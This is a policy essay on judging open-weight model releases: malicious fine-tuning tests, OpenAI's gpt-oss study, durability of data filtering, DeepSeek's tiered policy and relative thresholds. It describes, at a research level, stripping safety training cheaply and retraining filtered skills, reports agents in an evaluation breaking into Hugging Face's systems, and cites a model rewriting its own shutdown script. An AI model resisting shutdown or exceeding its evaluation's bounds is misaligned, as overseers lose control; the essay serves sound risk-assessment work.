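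The reply is much stronger for cyber security, because researchers have made the tests more realistic and the best models still pass. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

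In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Those were closed models working in large numbers, so the incident doesn't show what one person could do with an open-weight model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics within a week.

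## Testing the model an attacker could make

Most tests of open-weight models examine the version the developer published. They understate the risk, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the model before using it.

Attackers can cheaply train away a model's refusals, which exposes only abilities the model already has. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. According to Tse and colleagues, attackers don't have to collect harmful examples for this, because they can prompt the model to write them. Attackers can also make the model more capable by training it further on material from one field or teaching it to use tools such as a web browser.

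A published model and the version an attacker could make from it can score very differently on danger tests. The published gpt-oss-120b refused to answer long-form biology questions, but a private copy that OpenAI had trained further beat the estimated expert score of about 20 per cent on them.

A malicious fine-tuning test is meant to measure this gap before release. The developer trains a copy of its model, as an attacker might, to comply with harmful requests and to do well in a dangerous field. It then runs its usual dangerous-capability tests on the copy.

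### Who the attacker is

The result depends on how hard the developer tries, so it means little unless the developer states the skill, data and budget it assumed an attacker would have. "The model stayed below the threshold after fine-tuning" could describe a weekend's work on one rented chip or a million-dollar project by specialists.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* lists six attributes of an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers would set these in advance, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Access to training data should be listed separately, because material that teaches a dangerous skill can be harder to get than computing power.

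Tse and colleagues describe four levels of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain all of its weights and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. A strong team can publish its altered model for novices to use, so the model's developer should test against the strongest attacker it considers plausible, even if it mainly worries about novices.

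A defence could do well when tested under narrow assumptions about the attacker and fail under broader ones. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lets the attacker choose the data, the training objective and the number of updates, and the attack succeeds if the resulting model complies with harmful requests and is still useful. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) protects a small part of the model and excludes attacks that delete, bypass or retrain that part, because they take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The broader assumptions are right for a release decision, since an attack can take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning and still be easily within an attacker's means.

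### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI introduced malicious fine-tuning tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues published with the gpt-oss models in August 2025. The researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker who has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

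That budget is generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million if each H100 rented for $2 an hour. An attacker near the top of the assumed range could therefore have paid for the whole run, and would mainly have lacked OpenAI's expertise and data.

The study covered biology and cyber security. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cyber security, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

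OpenAI compared the results with those of its hosted model o3, which it had judged to be below the High danger level, and those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology (four tests) | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the extra training | Much better on several tests | Slightly better, within the margin of error |
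| o3 | One point ahead on one test, behind on three | Behind |
| The best open-weight rival | About level on two tests, slightly ahead on one, clearly ahead on one | Not compared |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. The model card, which reports results for a slightly different version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead on that test too. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

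Cyber training achieved little, partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which extra practice at hacking didn't fix. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts would be practical mainly for someone working unobserved, such as an attacker searching public code for flaws.

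OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model already came close, though according to the study it might add a small amount of new biological capability. These two conclusions contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

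### How far the result can be trusted

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so it compared the worst case for gpt-oss with less than the worst case for its rivals. This erred on the side of caution, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the rivals than it was. But attackers can fine-tune the rivals too, and the comparison did not show how dangerous they could become.

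The answer also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during the work. SecureBio's analysis was too early to include those two, and it found gpt-oss ahead of the one open rival it tested. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks earlier, it would have had a weaker case that the model added little.

Later techniques may get more out of the model. OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and it did not try further pre-training, which might have restored knowledge it had filtered out. It did try several alternatives, but having the model answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer brought no improvement, and none of the extra cyber methods added more than four percentage points. This is decent evidence that OpenAI had got most of what its 2025 methods could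 extract, but much weaker evidence about future methods, which attackers will be able to apply to the same weights.

The study's most serious weakness is that it relies on o3 as the benchmark. The evaluation organisation METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on one skill. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds registered in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 or below it, but they can't check how far o3 was from being dangerous. o3 is also a hosted model, so OpenAI can still tighten its safeguards.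 If open-weight models need a lower threshold, as Tse and colleagues argue, one could be no more capable than an acceptable hosted model and still exceed that threshold.

METR's review was useful but limited. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication and had one reference to an unpublished draft removed, though METR says its conclusions did not change. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for honest purposes and publish the result. Attackers could then use a model retrained on a much larger budget than their own.

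### Switching off the filters

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that developers should treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. The main government tests of that year's open models did not include this. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 while it was available only through Moonshot's hosted service. OpenAI's study still seems to be the most detailed public example of a developer attacking its own model before publishing it.

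Refusals hid less of what these newer models could do. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, and Tech Policy Press quotes the two institutes' finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But further training can still teach new skills to a model that already complies. This is a particular concern for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its hacking ability before release. Tests of the published version can't show how little it would cost an attacker to train that ability back in.

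DeepSeek's short-lived policy of December 2026 required a less demanding test than malicious fine-tuning. 观察者网 reports that before an open release, a model had to be tested for cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control without service-layer safeguards (the provider's own filters and monitoring). Testing without these safeguards shows how the model behaves when someone first downloads it.

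| Version tested | Provider's filters | Refusal training | Dangerous skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | On | Intact | As released |
| Without service-layer safeguards | Off | Intact | As released |
| Refusals removed | Off | Removed | As released |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Off | Removed | Raised as far as the tester can |

Switching off a provider's safeguards can change a test result a lot. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an assessment by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the safeguards and 12 per cent with them. A regulator who saw only the 12 per cent figure would underestimate how often the model does this when downloaders run it without the safeguards.

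Under its policy, DeepSeek also considered whether a model tended to use a dangerous ability, according to 新京报. This is useful for assessing the risk of accidents, since most people who download a model won't try to make it behave worse, but it is a poor guide to misuse by an attacker who retrains the model.

### Setting a margin from the measured gain

Few regulators could run a malicious fine-tuning test on every model. Testing the published version and leaving a safety margin for what attackers might add takes fewer resources, but the margin is hard to choose.

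Suppose a regulator decides that a model becomes dangerous at 70 points on a biology test. It guesses that fine-tuning could add 20 points, so it sets the limit for published versions at 50. Two models, A and B, score 46 and 48, so both pass. Their developers then run malicious fine-tuning tests, in which A reaches 58 and B reaches 73.

Applying the limit of 50 to the fine-tuned scores would fail both models. That is too strict for A, because the limit already includes 20 points for fine-tuning and the rule would count the same gain twice. A better rule replaces the guess with the measurement:

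limit for the published version = danger level − measured gain − allowance for better attacks

With an allowance of five points, the results are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score as published | 46 | 48 |
| Score after fine-tuning | 58 | 73 |
| Measured gain | 12 | 25 |
| Published version against the limit of 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Fine-tuned version against the limit of 50 | Fail | Fail |
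| Limit set from the measured gain | 70 − 12 − 5 = 53 | 70 − 25 − 5 = 40 |
| Published version against that limit | Pass | Fail |

The models' published scores differ by just two points, and both ways of applying the fixed limit treat the two models the same. Only the measured gain shows that A is acceptable and B is dangerous.

For a model that has had the full test, this is the same as requiring the fine-tuned version to score no more than 65. The margin is more useful for closely related models, such as an update trained in much the same way, because developers could apply the gain measured on the original. Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release, and a margin based on an earlier model should also stop applying after any such change.

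A regulator also needs a separate margin for each field. The gpt-oss study found large gains on some biology tests and almost none in cyber security. Much of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so a margin measured on a model that often refuses would be too large for one that rarely does. Measuring both scores without refusals would avoid this problem. The five-point allowance for better attacks remains a judgement, with no such measurement to support it.

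### Safeguards that survive further training

Some developers try to make it hard to add dangerous skills to their models. If they succeed, a model that would otherwise fail the danger test could become safe enough to publish.

The evidence on "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, is discouraging. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of a model's performance on hazardous-biology questions, and that none of the methods tested withstood such attacks.

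Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text, minus documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. When they then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, the filtered models were still resisting after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps.

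The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that is about $100, or a ten-thousandth of $1 million, the smallest seven-figure budget. The experiment is good evidence of durability against a skilled individual but weak evidence of durability against the attacker in OpenAI's study. But a bigger budget would not help proportionally, because attackers would also need more of the right text.

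Model size is another concern. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical text as a harmless substitute. At the largest size, undoing the best form of filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing an unlearning method. But larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training compute, to recover the filtered knowledge. If that trend holds for frontier models, filtering would still be harder to undo than unlearning, but an attacker could undo it with a smaller fraction of the original training compute.

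O'Brien and colleagues also confirmed that filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt. Theirs did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. An added defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much. That argument is reasonable for single facts but less convincing for a capable model that can combine hundreds of papers into a plan.

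OpenAI's filtering seems to have had little effect. The company removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and didn't have the same reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it and the two models differed in other ways. It does show that a developer's statement that it filtered the data is not evidence of safety.

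Several newer methods try to improve on filtering. *DETER* (2026) alternates ordinary pre-training with updates that suppress learning about a chosen subject, and reports that fine-tuning restores the knowledge much more slowly than after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers unwanted knowledge into particular parameters that the developer can then remove. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method, and its model relearned the text of the Harry Potter books about as slowly as one that had never seen them. That is a good result for unlearning, but further training can still teach a model a text it has never seen.

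None of these methods obviously carries over to cyber security. A developer can leave papers on dangerous biological viruses out of the training data and still have a useful general model, but hacking draws on the same coding and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

Toh and Jain would give the narrowest access to models whose safeguards testers have shown to be removable, and broader access to those that meet the safety requirements. The fairest way to apply this is to count a safeguard only through its effect on the test result. Testers should attack the safeguard directly, by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material the developer removed and giving it relevant documents during the test. If the developer of model B trained a filtered version that scored 35 as published and 60 after such an attack, that version should qualify, because 60 is below the limit of 65. If it reached 73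 again, the filtering should make no difference to the decision.

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a developer that discovers the problem just before release would have to train the model again to add it. Training two small models, one with the filter and one without, would give an early indication of whether filtering was worthwhile, but the full-sized model would still need its own test.

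## Thresholds set by comparison with existing models

Dangerous-capability tests, with or without fine-tuning, measure how much a model could help an attacker, but not what help the attacker could get elsewhere. If people can already download an equally capable model, publishing another may add very little danger.

### From marginal risk to a rule

Tse and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Sayash Kapoor and others, argue that a release adds minimal risk, called marginal risk, if the model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They want developers to compare each candidate model with existing tools and proprietary models, and note that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

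Nobody can measure marginal risk directly, so a rule has to compare test scores instead. The simplest version allows a release if

c − r ≤ d

where c is the candidate's score on a danger test, r is the best score among the reference models, and d is the largest increase the regulator will accept. If r is 60 and d is 5, a developer may publish a model that scores 63 but not one that scores 68. (An American export rule of 2025 also contained a comparison with the best open models.)

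This rule treats a model scoring below r as adding no risk because it assumes that attackers always use the most capable model they can get. But an attacker may choose a weaker model because it is cheaper or easier to run. AISI compared costs on tasks that both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. That difference matters to an attacker who needs many attempts. Score comparisons also miss differences in hardware requirements. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scores below R1 on every test, but it runs on machines too small to hold R1.

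### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek based its short-lived release policy of 3 December 2026 on comparisons with existing models. Press reports record the main terms of the 12-page summary it published. The policy covered cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

In each of these domains, DeepSeek would compare a candidate with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the closed frontier, meaning the leading models available only as hosted services. The results would put the candidate in one of three tiers.

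| Tier | Ability in the risk domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation, a test without safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

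TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek would rate each domain separately. A model could therefore be L1 in manipulation and L3 in cyber attacks, and reaching L3 in any one domain would trigger the strictest conditions.

A red line is an outcome the developer considers unacceptable whatever other models can do. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy referred to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The policy was only partly relative, because comparison with other models determined how closely DeepSeek would examine a model, while the red line was supposed to determine whether an L2 or L3 model was too dangerous to publish.

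The reports differ on when DeepSeek would test a model without its service-layer safeguards. 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) lists the test among the conditions for L2, whereas 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) describes it as a requirement for every model DeepSeek plans to publish. The broader version makes more sense, because DeepSeek can't tell whether a model belongs in L1 or L2 until it knows what the model can do without those safeguards. For L2 models, DeepSeek also said it would favour mitigations that keep working after release, which rules out most of the safeguards a hosted provider relies on.

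The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. So some members would be approving their own teams' work. DeepSeek partly reduced this conflict of interest by requiring a model's evaluators to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release.

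The policy's weakest point was the safety margin for L3, which relied on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. DeepSeek did not commit to publishing its full analysis. Each model card would list the risk domains covered, summarise the test results and give reasons for the release. An outsider could therefore learn that an L3 model had an adequate margin, but not how large it was.

The company could truthfully document that its model scores eight points below the red line, even though an attacker could fine-tune the model to score 12 points higher and cross that line. Testing without service-layer safeguards would not reveal this risk.

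If the remaining risk was unacceptable, DeepSeek would not proceed with the release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists its options as pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability. Removing the ability does little good unless it stays removed after further training.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework in November 2026 that uses zones instead of tiers. A model's zone depends on how much risk remains after mitigation, regardless of how the model ranks against others.

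In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the published model and for versions others might make, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer might release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or offer a hosted service while it decides whether to publish the weights. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer suspends or postpones its release. If reviewers move a published model into the red zone, nobody can recall it, so hosting platforms, downstream developers and defenders have to respond.

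Tse and colleagues would set limits by weighing deployment environment, threat sources, capability and societal resilience together instead of testing each separately. A model is over the limit when the risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. A country with good cyber defences could therefore tolerate a model that would be too dangerous elsewhere. This approach is hard to apply to open weights, because a developer can't publish them only in well-defended countries. The limit would have to reflect the places least able to cope, or at least those that attackers are most likely to target.

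The framework sets lower capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones because an open release rates worse on the same four dimensions. People will run the model in settings the developer can't control, and anyone from a casual user to a well-funded team can get it. The limit for a hosted model applies to the system as the provider runs it, with monitoring and refusals. For an open-weight model, developers should consider the most capability that a well-resourced actor could extract. For example, if a hosted system became unacceptable at 70 points on some test, an open-weight model might become unacceptable at 60. Tse and colleagues don't give a figure for the difference, and they allow that community safety work could justify raising the limit later.

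Comparison with other models matters less here than in DeepSeek's policy. It helps determine how much testing and oversight a release needs. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised evaluations, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation and some self-governance.

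A model well ahead of every open-weight rival but well behind the closed frontier would therefore need a red-line analysis under DeepSeek's policy, and possibly only a simplified evaluation under the framework. DeepSeek's comparison with other open-weight models is better for assessing misuse risk, because an attacker who wants a model that nobody monitors can choose only among open-weight ones. DeepSeek also made loss of control one of its four domains, while the framework leaves it out of its list of open-weight risks for lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

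Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as a practical example of choosing among release channels. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is hardly independent evidence that staging works. The company also withheld the weights for only two weeks, which is short compared with how long open models usually take to catch up with closed ones.

### How far open models trail

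AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. It matched an open model with the closed model whose results were most similar, and took the time between their release dates as the lag.

AISI compared average success rates on its 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it compared the average number of steps completed over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

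| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was already behind the frontier in cyber ability, so V4-Pro's lag behind the frontier on that test was longer than seven months.

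The short-task result is more reliable than the network results. AISI repeated the short-task comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. It treated the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. Also, when a model stalls partway through an attack, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

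AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI cautioned that its July estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June. This result largely answered the question. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while open models had become more capable at cyber tasks.

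With a lag of this size, DeepSeek's strictest tier, L3, would almost never apply in the cyber domain. A candidate reaches L3 only if it matches the closed frontier when it is released, and leading open models have typically matched the frontier of several months earlier. K3.1 Pro would probably have been L2, because it failed to complete AISI's hardest network, which newer OpenAI models had solved. Once Moonshot had published the weights, K3.1 Pro became a reference model. A later model slightly worse at hacking would therefore be L1 and could qualify for release without a red-line analysis, although no open model had been that capable before November.

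### Choosing and testing the reference

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, while K3 scored 32 per cent, which is 42 per cent of their average. On The Last Ones, K3 completed 60 per cent as many steps as the strongest American models. If a developer defined "level with the frontier" as at least half the leaders' score, K3 would qualify on The Last Ones but not on ExploitBench, so it would be L3 by one test and L2 by the other. A real policy would need a far stricter definition, but it would still have to specify the test.

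A closed model may also score differently depending on who tests it. AISI tested OpenAI's latest models on its hardest network with the models' cyber safeguards off. A rival such as DeepSeek would normally have to use the public service, where refusals could lower the score. A lower score would make the closed frontier look weaker than it is and move the L3 line down. This error is on the cautious side, but it could put a model in the wrong tier. Developers could avoid this by using results from government institutes, if the institutes had run the same tests on the candidate.

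Developers can and should give every open-weight reference model the same tools, removal of refusals and fine-tuning as the candidate. OpenAI gave that treatment only to gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. A developer that prepared the reference model more carefully than its own would make its release look safer than it was.

Comparisons also have a larger margin of error than single scores, because both scores are uncertain. If two models each answer about 60 per cent of 500 questions correctly and their errors are independent, the margin for the difference between them is

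1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.061

or about six points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Even so, a test of this length could easily fail to distinguish a candidate that is five points more capable than its reference from one that is no better.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best open-weight model on a biology test. The best score starts at 40, and experts believe models become dangerous at 60. Six developers then publish models one after another.

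| Release | Best open model before it | Candidate's score | Rise since the start | Relative rule | Fixed limit (below 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | 10 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 15 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 55 | 60 | 20 | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | 60 | 65 | 25 | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | 65 | 70 | 30 | Pass | Fail |

Every developer can truthfully say that its model added only five points, yet the best open model has gone from 40 to 70. The reason is that each release becomes the reference for the next:

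(45 − 40) + (50 − 45) + … + (70 − 65) = 70 − 40 = 30

Limiting each model to a five-point increase over the previous one does not limit the total increase across releases. If a new model came out every two months, scores could rise by as much as 30 points in a year. With a six-point margin of error, each developer might even report no significant difference from the previous model.

The harm may rise less evenly than the scores. If the step from 55 to 60 gives novices the one skill they were missing, the fourth release does far more damage than the third, but a rule based only on the size of the step gives the same result for both.

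Tse and colleagues recognise this problem, citing a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. They advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. DeepSeek's policy went slightly further. 智东西 reports that it required each risk estimate to record the model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. Recording the total is useful, but it constrains releases only if developers must withhold a model when the total reaches a set limit.

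The red-line analysis could do that. Each of the six models in the example is better than the best open model before it, so DeepSeek would place each in L2 and compare it with the red line. With the line at 60, DeepSeek should withhold the fourth. But if other developers then publish the models that score 60, 65 and 70, and DeepSeek's next model scores 69, that model is below the best open model and therefore L1. It needs no red-line analysis even though it is nine points past the line. The ordinary assessment might still stop it, since DeepSeek said it would not proceed with unacceptable risks, but it would be better not to rely on the tier meant for the least worrying models.

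Regulators can keep small increases in risk from accumulating across releases by fixing the reference at a certain date. OpenAI does this in its definition of High capability in biology, which counts the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. A 2026 model can't count as harmless simply because a 2025 model was nearly as good. But a fixed reference gradually stops describing what an attacker would have without the new model, which is what marginal risk is meant to be measured against.

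### When a closed model moves the line

DeepSeek's L3 line also moves when a company launches a stronger closed model. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a cyber test, the best closed model scores 60, and a developer wants to publish a model that scores 62. That model is L3, so the developer needs to document a safety margin. A week later, another company launches a closed model that scores 75. The developer's model is now L2 and no longer needs a documented margin, even though its weights are the same and an attacker could do as much with them as before.

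An open-weight candidate that solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, half the time would have been above the closed frontier when GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it, represented that frontier. The same candidate would have been below the frontier after the two Astra models came out.

There is some case for letting the threshold move. Defenders can use a stronger hosted model to find and repair software flaws, after which an open model of a given ability may do less harm. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. But repairs take months, whereas the L3 threshold rises on the day the hosted model launches. The argument is also much weaker for biology, because software updates don't protect people against pathogens.

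A delayed reference would fit the argument better. The developer would compare its candidate with the best closed models of, for example, six months earlier, which defenders would already have had some time to use. Compared with the best closed models of November 2026, K3.1 Pro would probably have been L2. Compared with those of six months earlier, it would have been L3, because they were at most as strong as Mythos 5 in June, which K3.1 Pro matched on AISI's new networks. Six months is arbitrary, and with the present lag it would put many leading open models in the strictest tier for cyber attacks. Some of those restrictions would be needless, but the tier would at least apply to some of the models it was designed for.

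### What withholding can still prevent

Supporters of relative thresholds have a good reply. In the six-step example, withholding the sixth model would keep the best open score at 65 but wouldn't bring it back to 40. If a model is only as capable as one people can already download, withholding it prevents almost no misuse and hurts small defenders who would have benefited from it. A fixed limit that ignores existing models would hurt them while adding very little safety.

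The argument that a comparable model already exists is convincing when that model is open-weight, equally capable, and no harder or more expensive to use. It is much less convincing when the existing model is hosted, because the provider can refuse requests and ban accounts. K3.1 Pro matched a five-month-old hosted model, but until November nobody could run a model that capable without a provider's supervision.

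Developers sometimes argue instead that somebody else will soon publish an equivalent model. If that is true, withholding a model might still give defenders several months, judging by the lags AISI measured, which is useful if they use the time. But each developer in the example could have made the same prediction about the next one, and the predictions would have come true partly because the developers acted on them by releasing their own models.

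The six developers could each make defensible decisions and still produce a result that none of them would have chosen. A regulator with authority over all six could prevent this by stopping the fourth release. If it had authority over only three, the others could continue, and the regulator would soon be restricting models that its own citizens could download from abroad.

A regulator could combine the two kinds of rule by allowing small increases below the fixed danger limit and none above it. In the example, developers could publish models that scored 45, 50 and 55, but not one that scored 60. If someone outside the regulator's control published a model that scored 60, developers under the rule could then publish models that scored up to 60, provided theirs were no cheaper to run and no easier to modify for harm. The rule would not make developers withhold capabilities that attackers already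 had, but it would stop them from adding another five points.

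## What laws and bills have used as the trigger

Training compute is the most common trigger in AI laws and bills, and the threshold is nearly always 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The rules differ much more in what happens above it. Most require the developer to report or publish information, and a few would forbid releasing the model. One American rule restricted only models whose weights were secret.

### Executive Order 14110

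President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyber attacks and evading human control. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt it. Both provisions suit open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

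The order required the Commerce Department to make developers of such models report their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

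The definition and the thresholds didn't always cover the same models. A model trained mainly on DNA isn't trained on broad data and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters, so it could exceed the reporting threshold without meeting the definition. "Tens of billions" also has no exact value.

Under the order, a developer whose model exceeded the threshold had to report to the government and could then publish the weights. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than any other open-weight model released while the order was in force, but well under half of the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

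On open weights, the order asked only for a public consultation and a report, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published in July 2024. NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It recommended that the government not restrict them "at this time" and instead collect evidence and stay ready to respond quickly to specific risks. It added that restrictions might become appropriate later.

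NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability were already available. If the first such model is open-weight, monitoring comes too late. The plan works better when hosted models gain the ability first, as they have in cyber security, because the government then has some months to prepare. But the government would need information from developers, and the order's reporting requirement ended less than six months after NTIA's report.

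### The export rule for model weights

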